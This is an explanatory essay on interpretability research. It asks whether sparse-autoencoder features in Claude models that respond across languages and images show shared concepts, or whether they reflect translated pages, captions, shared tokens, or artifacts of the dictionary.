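# Shared meaning or shared training data? Testing claims that a model's internal features are the same across languages and images

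## What is being claimed when a feature is called multilingual or multimodal?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many current models also accept images. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside such a network between the input and the prediction. Much of their recent work concerns *features*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that each seem to stand for one thing, such as a person, a city or a type of programming error. Researchers have reported that some features become active for the same thing whether a text mentions it in English, Chinese or Greek, and they call these features "multilingual". They have also reported that some become active when the model receives a photograph of that thing, and they call these "multimodal", from "modality",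 the technical word for a kind of input.

To call a feature multilingual or multimodal is to make the *invariance claim*, that the feature responds to the same concept whatever the language, script or medium. If a model has a single internal marker for deception, for example, a monitor that researchers build from English text might also work on Korean text or on screenshots. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) count the step from text to images among their reasons for optimism about interpretability as a safety tool, but they warn readers not to infer too much from it. Patterns in the training data could also explain why a feature responds across languages or media. The web is full of translated pages and captioned photographs, and a model trained on pages where "dog" often appears beside "perro" may link the two words without representing anything they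 share.

### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model uses many more directions than the space has dimensions by keeping them almost at right angles to one another. If both are right, a single number in the list means little by itself, and researchers have to recover the directions from a large sample of activations.

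Their usual instrument is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from March 2024. They recorded activity halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features. The first part of the autoencoder, the *encoder*, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each feature $i$:

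$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

In words: measure how far the activity extends along the weights for that feature, add a constant, and replace any negative result with zero (ReLU is the name of that last step). Most features come out at zero. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original activity:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

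Each of the $F$ features has its own direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the *sparsity penalty*, which grows with feature activity and so pushes the autoencoder to explain each token with few features. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily this penalty counts. Each feature's strength is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

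The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. So the model may have a shared feature for a concept even if the dictionary lacks one.

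The features in a dictionary come without labels, so researchers usually name each one from its *top-activating examples*, the inputs from a dataset on which it is most active.

### Data that comes in pairs

Several kinds of training data could teach a model to treat two forms alike. *Parallel data* is text that appears together with its translation, such as a manual that prints each paragraph in English and then in French. *Code-switching* is text that moves between languages without translation, as when a bilingual speaker starts a message in Spanish and finishes it in English. Captioned photographs are roughly the image equivalent of parallel data. *Paired data* covers both parallel text and captioned photographs, since each presents the same content in two forms side by side.

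*Co-occurrence* is a looser relation. Two items co-occur when they appear in the same document or context more often than chance predicts ($P(a,b) > P(a)\,P(b)$). Suppose that one web page in 100,000 mentions the Golden Gate and one in 1,000 mentions San Francisco. If the two were independent, one page in 100 million would mention both. The real figure must be far higher, and learning this association would help a model predict text. Items in different languages can co-occur without anyone translating anything, as when a Chinese travel page gives a hotel's English name.

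Each of these is a possible *confound* for the invariance claim, meaning a second cause that would produce the same observation. One cause might be that the model learned an *association*, a link between particular forms, which need not extend to forms that were never linked in training. The other might be that it learned an *abstraction*, a representation of what the forms have in common, which should extend to new forms of the same content.

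### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example is a feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary that is most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly active on other San Francisco sights, similar bridges and monuments. To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages that activated the feature, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Passages that activated the feature strongly got high grades. These grades measure specificity, which is whether the bridge is really there when the feature is active.

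The invariance claim also requires sensitivity, meaning that the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, in whatever form. "Scaling Monosemanticity" acknowledges that this was harder to test. The researchers knew of no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept, and a feature may stand for something narrower than its label, in which case it would stay inactive on texts chosen by the label. The multilingual evidence comes from what they call "a basic check". They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, removed any English in parentheses, and looked at which features were active. The paper prints sentences in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. On every one, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

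The feature did not rank first out of millions six times in a row by chance. But the test covers only one feature and one sentence per language, all from one encyclopedia, and the subject is a proper name. Names are the easiest thing to match across languages by rote, because a name refers to a single thing and has a fixed equivalent in each language. Removing the English parentheses ensures that the feature isn't merely firing on English words, but the Japanese, Korean and Greek sentences still spell out the sound of "Golden Gate" in their own scripts, while the Russian one translates the meaning. The published pages also keep the parentheses, which put the English name directly beside the local one. If those pages were in the training data, the model could have learned to pair the two names from them.

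With pictures the design looks stronger. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary on text alone, and the bridge feature nevertheless became active on images of the bridge. Their abstract describes the features as "generalizing to images despite text-only training", which a quick reader could take to mean that the *model* had learned from text only. It hadn't. Three steps need keeping apart:

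1. Anthropic trained Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts images.
2. The researchers ran text through the finished model, recorded its activity and trained the autoencoder on the recording.
3. They ran images through the same model and applied the encoder, unchanged, to the activity that resulted.

The autoencoder therefore learned when to activate the bridge feature without using any images. If an image activates it, the model itself must have represented that image and text about the bridge in overlapping regions of its space. This rules out one deflationary explanation, that the autoencoder grouped images and words because its own training data did. It doesn't show why the model's representations overlap, because the test controls only the autoencoder's training data and not the model's. Captioned photographs in step 1 would produce the overlap, and so would an abstract concept of the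 bridge.

For languages, there is even less separation between the autoencoder's training data and the model's, because Anthropic trained both on similar text. Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty with another question. They found that a concept tends to get its own feature once it is frequent enough in the data, but they could not tell how far this depended on the model's data and how far on the autoencoder's, because the two mixtures were so alike.

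### What is public about the model's training data

One could partly settle the question by counting how often the bridge's picture or its Greek name appeared beside the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the model's training data, but outsiders can't do that count. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical document released with the model, describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet as of August 2023, non-public data from third parties, data from labeling services and paid contractors, and data Anthropic generated itself. The section on training data doesn't mention captions or translations, and it gives no breakdown by language.

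Legal disclosure has added little. A California law, AB 2013, now requires developers to publish information about the data used to train their models, including models released since 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names specific datasets in its statement. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, an essay highly critical of the company's compliance, Anthropic lists four types of data, which are text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data. This confirms that the training data included images, which could already be inferred from Claude's ability to interpret photographs.

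Anthropic has published more detail about a much later model, Claude Opus 5, which it released in the European Union in July 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, including text and images interleaved as they appeared on websites and "some image and caption datasets". Anthropic says it deliberately included a wide range of languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton. The summary has no entry for translated text. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades such summaries, notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the only individual dataset Anthropic describes is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

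Captioned images are a realistic explanation for features shared across text and images, since one of Anthropic's models was demonstrably trained on them. But this doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet, which is more than two years older, was trained on them too. To test this explanation further, researchers need models whose training data they control, or tests that work without knowing the data.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

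A feature may be active in six languages without the model making any use of it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how features are used in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and newer Anthropic model. It uses a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to stand in for the blocks of neurons in all the layers, rather than reconstruct activity at a single point. The transcoder has 30 million sparsely active features. Researchers can use it to draw a graph of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. They then prune the graph to its most influential parts and test it by altering features in the original model.

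The researchers gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". In all three, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the prompt's language and steered the output into that language. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 (about three quarters) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (little more than a third) were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs.

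Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and put in synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was completing. When they instead replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, Haiku produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the features that track language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. For the synonym swap, they had to apply the features at six times their ordinary strength, though the point at which the output flipped, around four times, was similar across languages. However, the shared features for largeness often pushed more directly towards the English word than towards the French or Chinese one, and the researchers describe English as the default output.

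To see how far this went beyond one sentence, they took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph they recorded the set of features that were active anywhere in it, and compared the sets for two languages at each layer. Their measure is the *overlap*, also known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

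If 300 features are active on an English paragraph, 250 on its French translation and 150 on both, the overlap is 150 divided by 400, or 0.375. As a baseline they computed the same figure for unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. That matters, because some features are active on nearly any prose. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, with the gain most marked for pairs that don't share an alphabet, English with Chinese and French with Chinese. (The figure depends on the length of the text, as Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later found.)

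The unrelated baseline controls for features that are always on. It can't control for paired training data, which would raise the overlap for true translations without changing the baseline. Because the translations are fresh, these exact pairs of paragraphs are unlikely to have been in Haiku's training data. Memorization of whole passages is therefore a poor explanation for the overlap, though learned links between words and phrases are still a good one.

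The reported sharing may be overstated in some ways and understated in others. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. But a dictionary may also split one mechanism into several features, one per language, so the sharing they can count is a lower bound. The basic pattern is not limited to Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations and consistent circuits across languages in models retrained with different proportions of English, including mixtures with no dominant language. Those proportions determine how much of each language goes into a model, but not how often the same content appears in two languages.

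Anthropic made a bolder version of the claim in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a public post that accompanied the research. The company wrote that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", and suggested a kind of universal "language of thought". It reported that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does, and took this as additional evidence for "conceptual universality". The wording is hedged ("sometimes", "a kind of"), but the step from shared features to a space "where meanings exist" is an interpretation, and the post doesn't mention paired data as another possible cause of the sharing.

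### Three claims under one label

Calling a feature multilingual can mean that it fires on inputs in different languages, that it plays the same role in the model's computation for each language, or that it represents what those inputs have in common. People switch between these claims without noticing, though each requires different evidence.

Researchers can directly observe that a feature fires on both forms. Templeton and colleagues showed this for the bridge feature in a handful of languages and on pictures, and the overlap measurements show something similar across many features in Haiku.

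Whether it does the same work for both is a causal question, so answering it takes an intervention. When Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature influences the model's writing as expected, but not that it plays the same part when a Greek sentence or a photograph activates it. The swaps in Haiku come much closer to showing this, because features taken from English worked as expected in French and Chinese sentences. For the antonym prompts, the claim of shared work holds up well, with English somewhat ahead of the other languages.

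Neither experiment shows that a feature represents what the forms have in common. If Haiku had learned from bilingual word lists to map "petit" and "small" to the same internal direction, and had learned nothing more general, every feature downstream of that direction would still treat the two words alike. The overlap would be high, and the swaps would work just as they did. Interventions after the point where two forms converge can't show why they converge. Distinguishing an association from an abstraction requires testing the model on forms that training never linked.

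Templeton and colleagues partly ran a test of this kind on a different feature, one for errors in computer code. They found it active on a misspelled variable in Python, then tried to disprove the obvious interpretations. It was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme. It was inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English prose, but active on a division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. The Wikipedia check only changed the surface while keeping the concept, whereas these checks also removed the concept while keeping the surface. Not every feature was shared this widely. Features for Python syntax carried over to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to the more distant Haskell. The error feature was the one concrete case they had found of a feature spanning many programming languages.

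Even there, nobody checked whether the same bugs had appeared side by side in the training data, as they do in tutorials that compare programming languages. Anthropic did infer from its results that Claude should be able to learn something in one language and apply it in another, which would be harder to explain by paired examples alone. If a fact appears in training only in French, Claude can't have seen it paired with a Chinese version. But it may well have seen the words that express the fact paired with their Chinese translations, so a fair test would have to control for those pairings too.

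## How could training data produce the pattern without abstraction?

Training adjusts a language model so that it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next. If the model gave the right token probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for an even chance and about ten bits for one chance in a thousand. This formula has no term for languages or pictures. Shared features must therefore arise because they improve prediction, or as a by-product of how the model or the dictionary works. Either can happen without the model representing what the forms have in common.

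### Translated pages and captioned pictures

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, print a rental listing that describes a Toronto loft first in French ("magnifique et lumineux") and then in English ("Beautiful, bright"). Training on such a page could link the two languages as follows:

1. The model processes "lumineux", and the resulting activity remains available at every later token.
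2. After "Beautiful," many adjectives could follow, but the French text makes "bright" much likelier than the others.
3. Training strengthens the weights that carry information from "lumineux" to the prediction of "bright".
4. An economical way to carry it is for "lumineux" to activate a direction that already raises the probability of "bright" in English text. The two words then share a feature.

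The last step is likely rather than certain, since a separate lookup for each pair of words would also lower the penalty.

A small calculation shows how large the reward can be. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 documents contain "dog" and 5,000 contain "perro". If the two words were independent, chance would put both in $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 = 50$ documents. Suppose that 500 documents actually contain both. The *pointwise mutual information* compares the observed rate with the chance rate:

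$$\text{PMI}=\log_2\frac{P(\text{dog},\text{perro})}{P(\text{dog})\,P(\text{perro})}=\log_2\frac{0.0005}{0.01\times 0.005}=\log_2 10\approx 3.3\text{ bits}$$

"Perro" occurs in 0.5% of all documents but in 5% of those with "dog". When "perro" appears in a document with "dog", a model that ignores "dog" has a loss of about 7.6 bits, while one that uses it has a loss of about 4.3. Among 10,000 documents with "dog", 500 contain "perro", and using "dog" reduces the total loss on those by roughly 1,660 bits. It increases the loss by some 630 bits on the other 9,500, where the model gives "perro" a higher probability but the word doesn't appear, so the net reduction is about 1,030 bits.

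Documents that contain "dog" also tend to contain "leash" and, on bilingual pages, "correa", the Spanish word for leash. A model could therefore learn a loose cluster of dog-related words from both languages because they appear in the same documents. Translated text provides more precise information, because "perro" repeatedly appears in translations of sentences that contain "dog", and "correa" in translations of sentences that contain "leash". The model can learn from this which word translates which.

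Shao and colleagues classed about 2% of a 240-billion-token sample of English, German, Spanish and French web text as bilingual. Of that, about 14% was parallel text, 72% was code-switching, and the rest put unrelated passages in different languages on one page, such as a French notice about Flash Player after an English passage on forest fires. Parallel text made up around 0.3% of the sample, which would still be several hundred million tokens. Much of the French–English portion came from thesis abstracts, dictionaries and travel sites. When the researchers removed all the bilingual documents, translation quality fell by more than half, but most other cross-language abilities changed little.

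Captions work in much the same way. In a typical model that accepts images, a vision component converts patches of the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. If a photograph comes before the words "the Golden Gate Bridge at sunset", training favors image activity that makes "Golden" more likely. The language model already has directions that make the word more likely in text, so the vision component can lower the penalty by mapping the photograph onto them. A link learned this way depends on what captions name, so it should be strong for landmarks and weak for things that people photograph but seldom mention.

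### Tokens that two languages share

Some words are the same token in both languages. "Batman" and "actor" are spelled alike in English and Spanish, as are most numerals. The model stores one vector for each entry in its vocabulary and looks it up wherever the token appears, so a feature for Batman can be active in both languages from the first layer. Shared tokens may also make the representations of neighboring words more similar. If "film" and "película" both appear around "Batman", "Hollywood" and "2019", the model has similar evidence for predicting each of them. Shared tokens that have this effect are called *anchors*.

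To isolate the effect of shared tokens, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (*False Friends Are Not Foes*, 2025) trained 24 small models, covering six language pairs with four vocabularies each. They gave the second language's tokens new numbers, except those they wanted the two languages to share. In one condition, they shared only the half of the overlapping tokens whose meanings differed most between the languages. For English paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, these false friends had more similar representations in a middle layer than tokens that did match in meaning. A feature might therefore respond in two languages to words that have only their spelling in common.

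Anchors also affected performance. Kallini and colleagues taught each model to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, then gave it the same task in the second language. On Chinese, accuracy was 63% when the two languages shared all their overlapping tokens and 36% when they shared none. Guessing would give 33%. English and Chinese have different scripts, so the useful anchors were often English words inside Chinese text, which makes the effects of anchors and code-switching hard to separate in natural data. They also trained the models on shuffled sentences from a translated corpus, which gave both languages unusually similar content.

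Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used an even more controlled setup. They trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, and added invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Their score measures what a fact seen in copy $B$ is worth when the question comes in copy $A$. They fit

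$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count how often the fact appeared in each copy, and report $100\times\beta_B/\beta_A$. At 100%, reading the fact in the other copy is as good as reading it in one's own.

With no tokens shared, the score was −2.6%, indistinguishable from zero. Sharing the most frequent 2% of tokens raised it to 59.9%. The score depended on both how many tokens were shared and how often they appeared. Of two shared sets that each made up 8% of the vocabulary, the one that covered more of the running text scored 66.9% and the other 51.7%.

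Meaning mattered too. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English equivalents while keeping the Arabic word order, which raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary it reached only 3.0%, and spelling the Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%. So false friends carried almost no facts across, although in Kallini and colleagues' experiment they did bring representations together and help on a task. Similar activity doesn't guarantee that the model can use in one language what it learned in the other. (Each of Gaber and colleagues' scores comes from a single training run, and they advise against reading anything into differences of a few points.)

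A model learns from anchors during training. Removing them from a test sentence, as Templeton and colleagues did with the English names in parentheses, doesn't undo that learning.

### Writing inside pictures

A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge may include a road sign with its name, and postcards often have the name printed on them. If a model can read text in images, a feature that responds to the name in text may also activate on these pictures because the name is written there. The activation would then be weak evidence that the model connects the name with what the bridge looks like.

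This explanation fits the finding that features from an autoencoder trained only on text also respond to images. If the vision component turns a word printed in an image into activity similar to what the typed word produces, a feature learned from text should respond to the image, even if the model doesn't recognize the object shown.

Captions can encourage a model to read the text in images, because many captions repeat words visible in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examines this effect in CLIP, a type of model that learns to place each image close to its own caption and far from other captions. The paper compares CLIP models trained on different selections from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. Models trained on captions that repeated the writing in their images became good at spotting text. The model trained on images without writing did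 best on the other tasks, so learning to read can replace some of what a model would otherwise learn about how things look.

CLIP's training differs from next-token prediction, so this result doesn't measure how much other models depend on printed words. But it's easy to test whether a feature is responding to the words in an image. If it is, covering them should stop the response, and a sign reading "Golden Gate Bridge" in front of a blank wall should still produce it.

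### Languages with similar statistics

Words in two languages might match up even if no page, name or number connected the languages. Suppose the distance between two words reflects how differently people use them, and that in English "dog" and "cat" are 2 apart, "dog" and "bridge" 5, and "cat" and "bridge" 6. In an unknown language, words A and B are 6 apart, B and C 2, and A and C 5. The only assignment that preserves all three distances is A for "bridge", B for "cat" and C for "dog". If "dog" and "cat" had been equally far from "bridge", we couldn't have told them apart by distance. A larger vocabulary provides more distances to compare, but also more words that are nearly interchangeable.

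Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, showed that this works on real vocabularies. They began with vectors for English words and, separately, for words of another language, both learned from Wikipedia. Such vectors reflect co-occurrence. As they recall, one standard way of learning them amounts to compressing a table of pointwise mutual information between words and contexts. Then they proceeded in two stages:

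1. They adjusted a rotation of the English vectors until a second network could no longer tell them from the foreign ones.
2. They collected frequent words that had become each other's nearest neighbors, treated them as a provisional dictionary, and solved for the rotation that fitted it best.

The second stage minimizes $\lVert WX-Y\rVert_F$, where $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of the provisional pairs and $W$ is restricted to rotations and reflections. Without known translations, the method ranked a correct Spanish translation first among 200,000 candidates for 81.7% of English test words, compared with 81.4% for a map fitted to 5,000 known translations. For English to Russian, accuracy was 44.0% without known translations and 51.7% with them. For English to Chinese, it was 32.5% without them and 42.7% with them.

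*Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (Hoshen and Wolf, 2018) replaces the second network with repeated matching, which works if the two sets of vectors have similar enough distributions. Often they differ too much, and *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) reports that the early methods frequently failed outside closely related languages or comparable collections of text. Wikipedia is a favorable case because its editions cover many of the same subjects.

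More recent work extends the idea beyond single words. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a system that translates between the vectors that different models assign to whole passages. It was trained on two sets of a million passages, with no passage in common. On text similar to the training passages, the correct vector ranked first among 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. On medical records, the range was 1% to 100%. The method assumes that both sets are in the same language, so the results show that different models arrange the same kind of text alike, but not that they arrange different languages alike.

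In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched image and text vectors by comparing distances within each medium. They succeeded in many cases, though their method includes a search for sets of items likely to match.

In all these methods, researchers match two spaces after training. A shared feature requires more than such a match, because the same direction has to be active for both forms. If a model stored Spanish as a rotated copy of English, researchers could find the rotation, but the feature for "dog" would stay inactive on "perro".

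Gaber and colleagues found almost exactly this in their two copies of English. They compared matching tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, where 1 means the same direction, and rescaled it so that random pairings score 0. Matching tokens scored 0.012, but after the researchers fitted a linear map on 80% of the tokens, the remaining 20% scored 0.560. The model had learned much the same structure twice without joining the copies. These measurements come from the tables of token vectors, but most claims about shared features concern middle layers. Kallini and colleagues looked at a middle layer and found that words with similar meanings were somewhat more alike than words with different meanings, even when the languages shared no tokens. The difference was usually much larger when the languages shared tokens.

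Something else would have to bring the copies together, and limited capacity is one candidate. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, suggest that a model without room for a separate code for each language ends up reusing one code across languages. In BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public snapshots from different stages of training, they found that the neurons that best predicted a concept such as "earthquake" in different languages overlapped more as training went on. This fits their hypothesis, but many of BLOOM's languages also share tokens, which could cause the same convergence. Gaber and colleagues found no merging, but that isn't decisive evidence against the hypothesis, since they argue that their models had capacity to spare.

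*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) passed unpaired images and text through the same weights and reports individual neurons that respond coherently to both. It also proves that unpaired text can improve an estimate of the factors behind images. But the proof assumes we know how each sample depends on those factors, which is much of what a model would have to discover. Some of the encoders in the experiments, including CLIP, had already learned from captioned images.

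### When the dictionary does the merging

The sparse autoencoder can also join two things that the model keeps apart. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, traces this to the sparsity penalty, which in its usual *L1* form adds up the strengths of the active features. Suppose that the model has two directions $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$, each of length 1 and at right angles, and that both are always active together at strength 1. The dictionary can rebuild their sum exactly in two ways:

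$$\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2 \quad\text{costs}\quad 1+1=2$$

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{costs}\quad \sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$$

A single blended feature incurs a sparsity penalty about 29% lower, with no loss in reconstruction. *MetaSAEs* (2026) points out that the standard objective includes no separate penalty for blending.

The saving arises only when both directions are active *at the same token*, because the autoencoder rebuilds one token's activity at a time. If $\mathbf{u}_1$ is active at one token and $\mathbf{u}_2$ at another, the blended direction can recover at most half the squared length of either, leaving an error of 0.5 each time. On a translated page, "dog" and "perro" are different tokens. Their appearance in the same document therefore produces no saving from merging them, though it can still lead the model to link them. Merging could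 produce a saving if the model keeps "dog" active while processing "perro", as it might in a bilingual dictionary entry.

Experiments with artificial data, where the true directions are known, show how far autoencoders can merge separate features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), every example in the main experiments contained one item from each of two sets, like a color and a shape. The autoencoders tended to learn the combinations, and often still did so in a variant where three quarters of the examples contained a single item. There were only four items and four possible combinations, so representing each combination took no more features than representing each item. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that an autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but blended two features when one appeared only in the presence of the other.

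Partial correlation falls between these cases. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), a dictionary too small for all the features mixed two correlated ones when the sparsity penalty was weak, but not when it was strong. A dictionary with enough room kept them separate. Allowing too few features to be active at once also causes mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that in a toy model, this mixing grew with the correlation and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. It also reports that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active features.

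Merging by the dictionary is a weak explanation for the bridge feature, because the autoencoder had no image activity to merge with text and each Wikipedia sentence was in a single language. A merged feature might respond weakly to one of its parts, but as Till notes, the encoder can learn to keep it inactive unless both parts are present. Merging is a more serious concern for features that researchers have seen only on bilingual pages.

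### What each explanation predicts

These causes can combine. Translations of a few thousand common words might fix the rotation between two languages, and similar statistics could then align the remaining words. Conneau and colleagues' map from 5,000 known translations worked this way. So paired data may have played a part even when a feature responds to words that training never paired.

The predictions below therefore assume that each explanation acts alone. A "swap" means inserting features from a prompt in one language while the model completes a prompt in another, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku. Similar statistics and abstraction are the hardest explanations to tell apart, and some would argue they are the same thing.

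| Explanation | If training omits paired data | Words never paired | Rare scripts | Swaps between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired data | Sharing falls sharply | Little or no sharing | Weak sharing, because translations are scarce | Work for paired words and fail for others |
| Shared tokens | Little change while the anchors remain | Sharing for anchors and words used near them | Weak sharing, mostly through digits and foreign names | Work best between languages with many anchors |
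| Writing inside pictures | Falls if the omitted captions repeated the writing | Response wherever the word is visible | Response only if the model can read the script in images | No prediction, but covering the writing ends the response to a picture |
| Similar statistics | Little change | Sharing if both languages use the words alike | Script is irrelevant, but the model needs enough text | Work only if training has brought the two sets of directions together |
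| Merging by the dictionary | Falls if fewer tokens activate both directions | No sharing unless both directions are active at one token | Little sharing, because few tokens activate both | The blended feature promotes words from both languages at once |
| Abstraction | Little change | Sharing | Sharing once the model has learned the language | Work for any content that both languages can express |

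## Does sharing between languages survive when translated and mixed text is removed?

If models share features between languages because their training data contains translations side by side, a model trained without this paired text should share much less. Researchers can test this by training new models. The simplest way is to add no paired text, which means leaving out collections of translated sentences but otherwise using web pages as they come. A model trained this way may still learn from translations, because the web contains many of them. To ensure that no paired text is present, researchers must also search the pages and remove those that contain two languages.

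Researchers took some time to recognize that translated and mixed text in training data could explain sharing between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) lists explanations from 2019 and 2020 based on word fragments that languages have in common, similar distributions of text, and parameters shared across languages. Some researchers of that period already trained models on English and a renumbered copy of English, a design that Gaber and colleagues later refined. In 2022 Blevins and Zettlemoyer showed that stray foreign text in supposedly English training data can give a model abilities in other languages. In 2023 Briakou, Cherry and Foster examined how much of the translation ability of PaLM, a Google model, came from bilingual text included by accident.

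### Searching web text for a second language

Shao and colleagues came closest to training on ordinary web text with no paired text present. They split each document into sentences and ran a program that gives each sentence a confidence score for English and for the other language, say French. They averaged the scores over the document, counting long sentences for more, and rescaled them to add up to 1. From the two resulting shares they computed the entropy:

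$$H=-P_{\text{en}}\log P_{\text{en}}-P_{\text{fr}}\log P_{\text{fr}}$$

This score is zero for a document in one language and highest for an even split. Documents scoring above 0.1, about 5% of the corpus, went to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. It discarded documents wrongly flagged as bilingual and sorted the rest into parallel, code-switched and miscellaneous. The bilingual share was 2.8% for English with German, 2.4% for English with French and 1.6% for English with Spanish.

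Some paired text must have passed the filter. A cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to a document with roughly 1% to 2% of its text in the second language, so a 1,000-word English page with ten words of French stays in. An English sentence explaining that *perro* means "dog" probably stays in too, because the program classifies whole sentences and would label that one English. Translations on separate pages also remain, such as a company's manual published in English at one address and in German at another. The two versions don't appear together, so they aren't parallel data, but training on both does make the statistics of the two languages more alike. The filter did remove nearly every document that sets whole passages beside their translations, and the paired-data explanation relies mostly on those documents.

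Shao and colleagues trained four models of 1.35 billion parameters for each of the three language pairs. They trained the first on the original text and the second on that text without its bilingual documents. For the third, they put back only the parallel documents, and for the fourth, only the code-switched ones. They trained each of the 12 models only once, so small differences between them may be chance.

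### Translation collapses

The clearest effect was on translation. The scores below are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Direction | All text | No bilingual text | Parallel text restored | Code-switched text restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
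| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

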